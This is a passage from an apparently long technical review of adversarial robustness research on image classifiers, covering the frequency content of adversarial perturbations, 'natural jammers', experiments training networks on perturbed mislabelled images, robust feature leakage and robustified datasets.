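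A linear feature responds to stripes in fixed positions, so if the stripes of a texture shift from photograph to photograph, their contributions cancel on average. A convolutional network can respond to the texture wherever it appears, and can combine many weak patterns. The lower usefulness of fine-grained linear features is therefore consistent with the ImageNet result.

### Small filters as the source of high-frequency noise

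Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a standard network contain more high frequencies than those computed on an adversarially trained one. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, attribute the high frequencies to the architecture. They argue that, among the many weight settings that can fit the training images equally well, small convolution filters lead training towards those that make the network respond to fine detail.

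To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of layer:

- Fully connected layers link every input to every output.
- Full-width convolutions use filters as wide as the image.
- Small-filter convolutions use filters much narrower than the image.
- Locally connected layers look at the same small windows as small-filter convolutions, but learn separate weights for each position.

They attacked each network with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations. The small-filter convolutions produced strongly high-frequency perturbations, especially in the deeper networks. The locally connected networks produced less high-frequency energy, so the effect requires applying the same filter everywhere as well as using small windows.

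In another experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern for each class to the training and test images. They placed it at low, medium or high frequencies and adjusted its strength to the normal image content at those frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks (without ReLU units) with three hidden layers.

| Type of layer | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
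|---|---|---|---|
| Small-filter convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

Without a planted pattern, linear networks of these types reach only 35% to 41%. All four types learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the small-filter networks made full use of the others. A pattern that predicts the label well can therefore still have little effect on a network whose architecture makes that pattern hard to learn.

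The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Ortega Caro and colleagues use the uncertainty principle to show that narrower filters must spread their energy over more frequencies, but most of that energy can still be at low frequencies. The filter (1, 1, 1) is as short as the filter (1, −2, 1), yet it passes mainly low frequencies. Their proof for several layers only lowers an upper limit on the low-frequency share of the network's weights, so the share itself could stay the same.

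Another experiment compared a ResNet-18, trained only to about 80% accuracy to match the transformers, with vision transformers that used patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide. The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's, and giving each patch its own weights in the first layer lowered the frequencies further. Avoiding convolution did not make the networks robust, since PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for every transformer.

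On MNIST, however, the type of layer made no difference to the spectrum. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in handwritten digits, and conclude that the architecture and the dataset together shape the spectrum.

### The dataset as the source

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the frequency of adversarial noise depends mainly on the dataset, and that researchers came to see the noise as high-frequency because most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. They measured frequency with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and numbered its 64 patterns from 0 (flat) to 63 (finest).

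They first measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affected the network's highest score. For standard CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet they were already in the low to middle range before adversarial training. The pattern was similar for VGG-16 networks and L2 attacks.

The next experiment restricted PGD to chosen frequencies. At each step, the attack converts the input gradient to the frequency domain, removes the unwanted frequencies, converts the result back to pixels and changes each pixel according to the sign of the result. Taking signs puts some energy back into high frequencies, so the restriction is only approximate under an L-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against standard networks, and low-frequency attacks worked better against adversarially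 trained ones. On the other two datasets, both kinds of network were vulnerable to much the same frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images with missing frequencies. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies (0 to 15) reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. This is compatible with the 50% accuracy that Yin and colleagues obtained from fine detail alone, because high frequencies can predict an ImageNet label and still add little when coarser information is available.

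Image size could confound this comparison, because the same number of pixels covers more of a CIFAR-10 picture than of an ImageNet picture. Maiya and colleagues therefore repeated the gradient measurement on shrunken TinyImageNet and ImageNet images. They report similar behaviour, which suggests that resolution alone doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

### Whether adversarial noise is always high-frequency

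The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because each study mostly varied one factor. Maiya and colleagues mostly compared datasets. The two architectures they tested, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, are both convolutional networks with small filters, so comparing them could not reveal the effect that Ortega Caro and colleagues describe. Ortega Caro and colleagues mostly varied the architecture and used only datasets of small images, though their MNIST result shows that the dataset matters too.

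*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a perturbation's frequencies depend on both the dataset and the frequencies the model relies on. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to rely on particular frequency ranges. With the same constraint, accuracy under attack differed by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

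Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, kept the dataset fixed and changed the architecture. They blurred PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, then restored the higher frequencies in stages. For standard convolutional networks, accuracy on attacked and clean images was almost the same at low frequencies. As the attacked images became clearer, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the harmful high frequencies returned. For vision transformers, accuracy on attacked and clean images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, so part of the attack's effect was in the low frequencies.

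The studies disagree about Tiny ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to convolutional networks on this dataset too, while Maiya and colleagues and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* attribute more of the effect to low frequencies. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Blurring an attacked image removes part of the perturbation, but it also removes detail that helps the network classify the image. Maiya and colleagues had criticised tests that remove frequencies, because removing the low ones destroys much of the information about the label.

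Adversarial noise is not always high-frequency, and an attacker can often choose its frequency range. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 400 samples with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Low-frequency PGD succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency PGD 82%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that a standard model's perturbations contained less high-frequency energy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as the dataset explanation predicts.

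High frequency is a poor test for non-robust features because a low-frequency perturbation can also reverse a useful feature. High-frequency perturbations may contain checkerboard patterns that come from the network's strides and pooling and needn't predict anything.

### When fine detail misleads a network without an attack

If standard networks rely on fine detail, that detail should sometimes mislead them on ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the unmodified images, then sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

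| Correct network | Name of the set | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Common | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Standard only | Spurious | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Robust only | Jammed | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | Uninformative | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The Jammed Set contains only images that the robust network got right and the standard one got wrong, so the robust network necessarily does better on it. Zhang and colleagues tried 17 robust networks, and the set made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the images, depending on the network. They attribute the standard network's errors to "natural jammers", non-robust signals in a photograph that point to the wrong class.

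They then tested whether fine detail was responsible. A low-pass filter that removed frequencies above 50 cycles, out of a possible 112, raised the standard network's accuracy on the Jammed Set from 0% to 31.8%. On the Common Set, the same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. On the Spurious Set, a stronger filter with a cutoff of 30 cycles lowered accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

Small changes in position also mattered. After Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% of each image at the edges and resized it, 738 of the 2,140 images left the Jammed Set and 873 new ones entered. They call this dependence on both fine detail and position "spectral–spatial locking", meaning that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with particular structures in the image.

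Their causal test, frequency grafting, combined the low frequencies of a Common image with the high frequencies of a Jammed image. If the fine detail were misleading by itself, the hybrid should often get the same wrong label as the Jammed image. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairs. As a check, they split Jammed images into low and high frequencies and recombined them, and 99.9% kept the wrong label.

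The test is good evidence that the fine detail doesn't work like a universal perturbation, which would carry its label to any image. It is weaker evidence for locking, because many Jammed images may lie close to a decision boundary, where the coarse content already slightly favours the wrong class and the fine detail tips the balance. Blurring or cropping would then correct some of them, and grafting their fine detail onto an image that both networks classify correctly would rarely have an effect. Shifting the high frequencies of a Jammed image against its own low frequencies would test alignment more directly.

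The way the images were selected adds to this doubt. Any two imperfect classifiers disagree on some images, and if we select images that one of them got wrong, almost any small change will correct a few. Sorting the images with two standard networks, trained from different random weights, would show how much of the effect is specific to non-robust features. The standard network was also less confident on the Jammed Set (0.52 on average) than on the Spurious Set (0.66).

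Jamming depends on the networks as well as the photograph. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two Jammed Sets as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.40 to 0.47 when they changed only the robust network's training budget, and usually below 0.15 between architectures. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so some images mislead several architectures, but most do not. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim about turnover to the mild transformations they tested, and note that their transformers and convolutional networks had different training recipes, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of architecture.

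*Natural Jammers* is consistent with the claim that non-robust features are useful. Usefulness is an average over the data, so a useful feature can still indicate the wrong class on some images. For example, a feature with values +1 and −1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label is wrong 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found more than twice as many images that only the standard network classified correctly as images that only the robust network did, as we'd expect if non-robust features help on average. We can't attribute the whole difference to non-robust features, however, because adversarial training may also change how well a network uses the robust ones.

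## Training classifiers on perturbations alone

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed images with wrong labels. They perturbed every training image towards a target class, labelled it with that class, and tested the new networks on ordinary images with their true labels. The visible content of the training images couldn't teach the networks the right answers, so the researchers reasoned that any success must come from the perturbations.

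### How the experiment works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a standard model, here a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image with targeted PGD, so that this model assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label, and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, starting from fresh random weights.
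6. Test the new network on unperturbed test images.

PGD took 100 steps of length 0.1. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The perturbed images look almost the same as the originals, so a person would think the labels are wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues built two relabelled datasets from each collection. In D_rand, the target class is chosen uniformly at random from all classes, including the true one. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images therefore keep their correct label, but the labels are unrelated to what the photographs show. In D_det, the target is always the next class in the list, so cats are labelled "deer" and dogs are labelled "frog". The visible content predicts these training labels perfectly, but a network that relies on it will classify an unmodified photograph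 of a dog as a frog.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so both relabelled datasets taught the new networks a great deal about ordinary images.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge. Guessing among the nine classes gives 11%, but the dog class combines 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If each original class supplies the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. The relabelled datasets did not encourage this answer, since D_rand makes all labels equally common and D_det gives the dog photographs another label. Still, 64.4% is less impressive than it looks next to 11%.

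Ilyas and colleagues reported the accuracy at the end of training, not the best value during training, because a validation set built the same way as D_rand or D_det can't be used to tell when a network has become good at ordinary images. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers had collected. The D_rand network reached 55% and the D_det network 44%, so the result doesn't depend on the usual test images.

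As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with a robust model in place of the standard one. Perturbations within the budget rarely change a robust model's prediction, so these images should contain few non-robust features of the target class. The new networks scored 25.2% on ordinary images after training on D_rand and 5.8% after training on D_det. When they shifted the test labels by one class, as in training, the second network scored 65.5%, so it had learned to label dogs as frogs, for example. The network trained on the original D_det matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2%.

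### From accuracy to non-robust features

Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In the first, an attack changes a pattern that the classifier depends on but that means nothing in natural images. A new network trained on the perturbed images would learn the same meaningless pattern and fail on ordinary photographs. In the second, the attack changes patterns that help to classify natural images, so the new network can use them on ordinary photographs. The accuracies in the table rule out the first world as a complete explanation of PGD perturbations.

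To go from there to the claim that attacks succeed by reversing non-robust features, we need four premises:

- The labels alone give away nothing about the true classes.
- The perturbation doesn't teach the new network robust features.
- What the new network learns reflects the data, not just the particular network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked.
- The patterns that help the new network are also the ones that fooled the old one.

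The premise about labels is well supported. The rule for choosing targets picks them either at random or based on the true class, without using the details of the image. The control with the robust model confirms that shifted labels alone don't produce a good classifier. The other premises need more support.

### Why fixed targets are the harder test

We can see the difference between D_rand and D_det in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the first coordinate matches the label y 95% of the time and each of the 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03y. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε towards a target t adds εt to each of them. With only two classes, D_det always uses the opposite class as the target, so t = −y.

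Suppose the new learner has unlimited data and weights each coordinate by its average product with the training label. In D_rand, y and t are unrelated, so the original content averages to zero and every coordinate gets a weight of ε. In D_det, the original content is negatively correlated with the new label, so a weak coordinate gets a weight of ε − 0.03 and the first coordinate gets ε − 0.9.

| Budget | Training set | Weight of the first coordinate | Weight of each weak coordinate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
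|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | D_rand | 0.06 | 0.06 | 99.87% |
| 0.06 | D_det | −0.84 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| 0.02 | D_rand | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99.87% |
| 0.02 | D_det | −0.88 | −0.01 | 0.1% |

With a budget of 0.06, the attack reverses the weak coordinates, and a model trained on either dataset learns to classify ordinary inputs. With a budget of 0.02, the average of the weak coordinates counts as a robust feature. Training on D_rand still produces an excellent classifier, but training on D_det produces one that is almost always wrong.

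The success of D_rand isn't enough to show that a perturbation contains non-robust features. Random labels remove every existing correlation between features and labels, so even a tiny change to a robust feature creates a new one. D_det leaves the robust features strongly correlated with the original class, so a feature can help the new network only if the attack changes it enough to overcome that correlation.

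### Robust feature leakage

The push on robust features in D_rand is called robust feature leakage. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took the ten linear features of a robust linear model, one for each class, and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features. Because the features are linear, he could prove that they are robust to L2 perturbations of length up to 0.25.

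The new classifier reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det. The D_rand result is well above the 10% expected by chance, so some robust information leaks. The D_det result is below chance, as we'd expect if the robust features still pointed to the original classes.

Goh compares the linear classifier's 23.5% accuracy with 88% for the full D_rand experiment, but the 88% is from a different dataset. Goh tested his classifier on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues obtained 63.3%. Their 87.9% was on Restricted ImageNet. Leakage looks more important in D_rand with the correct figure, because the linear classifier reaches 37% of the full network's accuracy instead of 27%. If we first subtract the 10% expected by chance from both accuracies, the share is 25% instead of 17%. Goh's comparison figure for D_det, 44%, does match CIFAR-10,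 so that comparison doesn't change.

These shares are only a rough guide, because the accuracies from different features aren't additive. Goh also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, since a deep robust model might pick up leakage that ten linear features miss. The control with a robust model supports this concern. A new network trained on its D_rand images still had 25.2% accuracy, even though those images should contain few non-robust features of the target class. The network's accuracy had been even higher earlier in training.

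Goh proved his features robust only to perturbations of length up to 0.25, while the attack used 0.5, so in principle it could have reversed some of them. The D_det result makes this unlikely, because training on D_det should have given more than 10% accuracy if the attack had reversed many of them.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about D_rand and explain that leakage was one of their main reasons for building D_det. Goh agrees that D_det is less vulnerable to leakage, and finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy of classifiers trained on it. His test can't rule out every form of leakage through a deep network, but such leakage would have to overcome visible content that predicts the wrong class in every training image.

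### How well the result holds up

Other researchers have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both datasets in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. In 2019, Nakkiran built two versions of D_det with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and only ten PGD steps. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the test labels are shifted by one class, as in training.

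| Source | Budget | D_rand, true labels | D_det, true labels | D_det, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 0.5 in L2 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | – | 62.0% | 33.4% | – |
| Nakkiran | 2.5 in L2 | – | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | 8/255 in L-infinity | – | 23.7% | 40.4% |

The basic finding is solid, since every version of D_det gave much more than 10% accuracy, but the size of the effect is less stable. Crawford and colleagues almost exactly matched the D_rand result but fell ten percentage points short on D_det, the more informative of the two.

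Engstrom and colleagues point out that their D_det network followed the non-robust features more often than the robust ones, and argue that it would have relied mainly on the visible content if PGD had leaked only a little of the target class. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the network did rely mainly on the visible content, scoring 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. Useful patterns were still present, because a network that had learned only the visible content would score near zero on the true labels. But we can't conclude that networks generally prefer non-robust features when both kinds are available.

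Nakkiran notes that someone who could imperceptibly change every training image could make a network confuse classes without changing any labels. If we shift every label in D_det back by one class, each image regains its true label, but its perturbation still points to the next class. A network trained on these images should then label ordinary images one class too low, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Based on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, it would do so 43.7% of the time.

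### Biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried the random-target version on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST, OctMNIST, OrganSMNIST and BreastMNIST. They include tissue slides, X-rays, CT and ultrasound.

They trained a wide residual network on each dataset and kept the training images it classified correctly. They then perturbed these 32-by-32-pixel images towards random targets with 100 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Because some classes are much more common than others, they report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes, so a classifier can't score well by always guessing the most common one.

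The networks trained on relabelled images scored well above chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. A network trained on the original PathMNIST images reached 88.55%. Doubling the budget to 8/255 raised some results and lowered others, but all stayed well above chance.

Mouton and colleagues attribute the accuracy to non-robust features alone. Their design doesn't fully support this, because random targets allow leakage and the study had no fixed-target version. PneumoniaMNIST's having only two classes complicates the comparison further. If a random target can equal the true class, half of the images keep their correct label. If it can't, every label is reversed and the dataset is a D_det. Mouton and colleagues say that the robust features are uncorrelated with the new labels, which fits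 the first case.

Their other experiments tested how much these features contribute when a network can use all the features in an image. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. On test images with added blur, noise, compression or changed contrast, the adversarially trained networks did better, reaching 45.78% on PathMNIST and 60.90% on OctMNIST, compared with 24.89% and 27.72% for ordinary ones. The networks trained on relabelled images mostly fell to just above chance on these altered images, except on PneumoniaMNIST.

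The patterns in the perturbations seem useful mainly on images that closely resemble the training data. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial changes to images, and note that images from another hospital or scanner might give a different result. They also used only convolutional networks and low-resolution images.

### Whether the new network just copies the old one

Distillation means training one network to imitate another, usually by using the first network's outputs as labels. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the relabelled datasets are an indirect form of distillation. The attacked network determines the perturbations, so the dataset contains information about that network. In support, he showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations.

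Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it misclassified, each labeled with the model's incorrect prediction. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set, although none of its training images was correctly labeled or perturbed.

Wallace then used images from an unrelated task. He trained a small network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and labelled each FashionMNIST clothing picture with the digit the network predicted, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of real MNIST digits. This rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the clothing pictures to have the same mean and variance as the digits.

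In a third experiment, Wallace placed 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. He then perturbed each point until the network changed its answer, and trained a new network on the perturbed points with the wrong labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Coin flips would do at least as well about 1% of the time. Because the original labels followed no pattern, the new network can only have copied the first one's decision boundary.

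Engstrom and colleagues reply that their result also holds when the new network has a different architecture from the attacked one. The new network must therefore be copying features, as they claim, because it can't copy weights from a different architecture. If the attacked network had been fooled through useless features, copying them wouldn't help the new network classify ordinary images.

They explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse in a meadow a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. In this experiment, the information comes from which images get which wrong label. In D_det, the target label depends only on the true class, so the information has to come from the perturbation.

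The random points are harder for the reply to explain, since no feature in them could be useful in general. Engstrom and colleagues argue that such examples don't carry over to deep networks. A few labelled points are enough to determine a simple classifier, but a deep network can fit the same points in many ways, so a second network trained on the first one's labels need not learn the same function. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. They also point to perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, which fool the first network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. If a large set of images labelled according to the first network were enough to copy it, the new network should have learned the true classes from those images too.

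Distillation and learning from features are largely two descriptions of the same process, because the attacked network learned its features from the data and the new network learns some of them from the perturbations. However, a perturbation can also contain a part that exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The new network's accuracy shows that the perturbations contain useful features, but not how much of the attack's success depends on them.

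### Learning from perturbations and transfer

If the useful part of a perturbation is also what fools networks, architectures that learn more from one network's perturbations should also be fooled by them more often. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on a version of D_det made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. Separately, they trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled it. The architectures that learned more from D_det were also easier to fool. This was still true when they counted only the cases where the fooled network predicted the attacker's target class.

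Nakkiran's perturbations also taught a network more when they transferred better. His L2 perturbations led a freshly trained ResNet-18 to the target class 82.5% of the time, and a network trained on them reached 33.2% accuracy. For his L-infinity perturbations, the figures were 52.1% and 23.7%. But the L2 perturbations could have an L2 length of 2.5, while the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74, so the greater length may explain both higher figures. Engstrom and colleagues add that his non-transferring perturbations fit the trend across the five architectures, because they transfer little and networks learn little from them.

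This is the best evidence that the patterns the new networks learn are involved in fooling classifiers. But it covers only five architectures, and the trend across them could have another cause. An architecture similar to a ResNet-50 may respond to the same patterns because its layers are similar. It would then learn easily from a ResNet-50's perturbations and also be easy to fool with them, whether or not most of each perturbation consists of useful features.

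### How a faint perturbation can teach a classifier

It may seem odd that something that looks like noise could teach a network to recognise animals. In a linear classifier, we can work out how this happens. Suppose that gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of some training images to the weights, with a positive sign for images of class +1 and a negative sign for images of class −1. The final weights are therefore

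w = Σᵢ cᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its label, and cᵢ is a positive number that depends on how much the image contributed during training. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation towards class +1 is ε·w/‖w‖, a faint mixture of all the training images, one class minus the other. No single image is visible among the thousands, but the mixture still contains what distinguishes the classes.

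Now suppose that a second learner receives images with random targets t, each perturbed by ε·t·w/‖w‖. If it weights every pixel by its average product with the label, as in the earlier example, its weights are

average of t·x + ε·w/‖w‖

As the number of images grows, the first term shrinks because the random signs cancel, while the second stays the same because every image contributes the same pattern with the sign of its label. CIFAR-10 pixel values typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the full range, so an image has an L2 length of about 14 after we subtract the average image. Averaging over 50,000 images shrinks the first term to a length of about 0.06. With the budget of 0.5, the perturbation is only about 1/28 as long as the content of a single image, but eight times as long as the content that remains after averaging. That remaining content lies mostly in the coarse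 directions along which photographs vary most, so it can do more harm than its length suggests.

The second learner thus recovers a noisy copy of w, including robust features, non-robust features and any chance patterns from the first training set. This fits both Wallace's account and that of Ilyas and colleagues. The copy classifies new images well only if w does.

The calculation also shows that, in a linear model, a dense perturbation can carry more information about the classes than a very sparse one. An L2 perturbation encodes the relative sizes of all the weights, while an L-infinity perturbation encodes only their signs. An L1 perturbation changes the same single pixel in every image, so the second learner would get almost no information about the rest of w. A perturbation can be dense, however, even if the classifier learned nothing useful.

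Deep networks fit this picture only in part. Their input gradient changes from image to image, so their perturbations don't all repeat one fixed pattern. In an infinitely wide network with a fixed neural tangent kernel, the prediction is a weighted sum with one term for each training image, and so is its gradient. If the layers are fully connected, each term in the gradient is a multiple of a training image plus a multiple of the image under attack. The perturbation is still largely a mixture of training images, but the proportions depend on the image under attack.

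The calculation explains how a faint, noisy-looking pattern can contain information about the classes. But the networks in these experiments are convolutional and of ordinary width, and their features change during training, so the calculation can't predict the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, or explain why other versions of D_det gave lower accuracy.

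## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the learner

The relabelled datasets show that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that help classify photographs. The photographs alone might determine these patterns, in which case any accurate classifier would learn them, or the patterns might depend on how a particular kind of network processes the photographs. Ilyas and colleagues investigated this by changing the training images while keeping the training method the same.

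### Rebuilding the training images

They wanted a training set in which only robust features predict the label. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so they let an adversarially trained model decide what to keep. For each training image x with label y, they built a replacement:

1. Pick a second training image x₀ at random, without looking at y.
2. Run x through the robust model and record the outputs of its penultimate layer, g(x).
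3. Change the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent until the robust model's penultimate outputs are as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the changed image, x_r, with the label y.

The third step minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂. The stored images make up the robustified dataset, D_R. If x shows a dog and x₀ a ship, x_r contains whatever the robust model uses to recognise the dog. Everything else comes from the ship picture, and because x₀ is chosen at random, that content is unrelated to the labels across the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce this condition. They assumed that gradient descent does not change features the robust model doesn't use.

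As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model and called the result D_NR. These images tend to look like x₀, so a person would think the labels are wrong, as with D_rand and D_det.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, shows where the difference comes from. A robust classifier in this model uses only the reliable coordinate, so the third step copies that coordinate from x and leaves the weak ones as they were in x₀. An ordinary classifier relies mainly on the average of the weak coordinates, so the reliable coordinate, which an observer would notice, still comes from x₀. The third step then moves each weak coordinate by only about 0.06 if x and x₀ belong to opposite classes.

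Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on both sets with standard training. Networks trained on either set had good accuracy on ordinary test images, but only those trained on D_R also had substantial accuracy under attack. The pattern held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the model used to build the set, so the images don't simply encode one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is a property of the dataset as well as of the training method.

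In their later reply, Engstrom and colleagues used D_R as a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient, such as batch normalisation or stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset. They also said they had never meant to call the dataset the only cause of this vulnerability.

The experiment with D_R better supports the narrower claim that changing the training images can change how robust a network becomes. It doesn't show that every learner trained on ordinary photographs must use non-robust features. Building D_R also required copying a model that adversarial training had already made robust.

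### How much robustness the images pass on

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and compared the new networks with an adversarially trained one. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 100-step targeted PGD attack with an L-infinity budget.

| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
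| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| D_R, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| D_NR, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | – | 2.0% |

With a perturbation budget of 3/255, the D_R network is far more robust than an ordinary one, which confirms the original finding. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, it has almost no robustness left. Crawford and colleagues use the term "robustness gap" for the difference in robustness between the D_R network and the adversarially trained network.

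In *Can We Achieve Robustness from Data Alone?* (2022), Tsilivis, Su and Kempe had already doubted the result. According to Li and colleagues, they claimed that training on D_R does not produce networks that are robust to AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget, and they trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images.

Li and colleagues trained networks on the same version of D_R with and without flips and crops. This augmentation raised accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack from 4.27% to 12.37% at a budget of 4/255, and under L2 AutoAttack from 8.24% to 19.49%. Clean accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 81.8%. Both runs used the same stored images, so the training procedure accounts for more than half of the robustness that D_R seems to provide.

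### Why fragile features come back

Crawford and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Training on D_R might not protect a network against adversarial bugs, which are perturbations that exploit quirks of one trained network. Or the network might still learn non-robust features from images meant to contain none. They tested whether the perturbations also affected an ensemble of similarly trained networks. At 8/255, most of the perturbations that succeeded against the D_R network also affected the ensemble, which favours the second explanation.

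Crawford and colleagues then built a second-order dataset by repeating the procedure for D_R, but matching the penultimate outputs of the network they had trained on D_R. If that network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like their labels. Instead, they looked more like their starting images, as the images in D_NR do. The researchers concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged.

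The pictures are compared by eye and provide less evidence than they seem to. If an image still looks like its starting point, only small changes were needed to match the target's representation. That means the network is fragile, which the accuracy of 2.0% had already shown. We can't tell from the pictures whether the small changes involve useful features or quirks, so the case for re-emergence depends mainly on the ensemble measure.

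Crawford and colleagues explain re-emergence by arguing that a dataset does not determine a unique set of features, because features also depend on how a network processes the image. Suppose each training image has three pixels, all equal to its label, +1 or −1. Their average also equals the label. If the label is +1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can lower the average from 1 to no less than 0.5. The first pixel plus the second minus the third also equals the label, but the same attacker can lower it from 1 to −0.5. The average is therefore a robust feature and the other combination is not, even though they are equal on every training image.

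A linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero weights would learn the average, but a deep convolutional network might not, since its filters often subtract neighbouring pixels from each other. If it doesn't, removing non-robust features from the images wouldn't be enough, because the network could build new ones from the robust patterns that remain.

### Learning without labels

The stricter test of usefulness that Li and colleagues proposed compares ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels:

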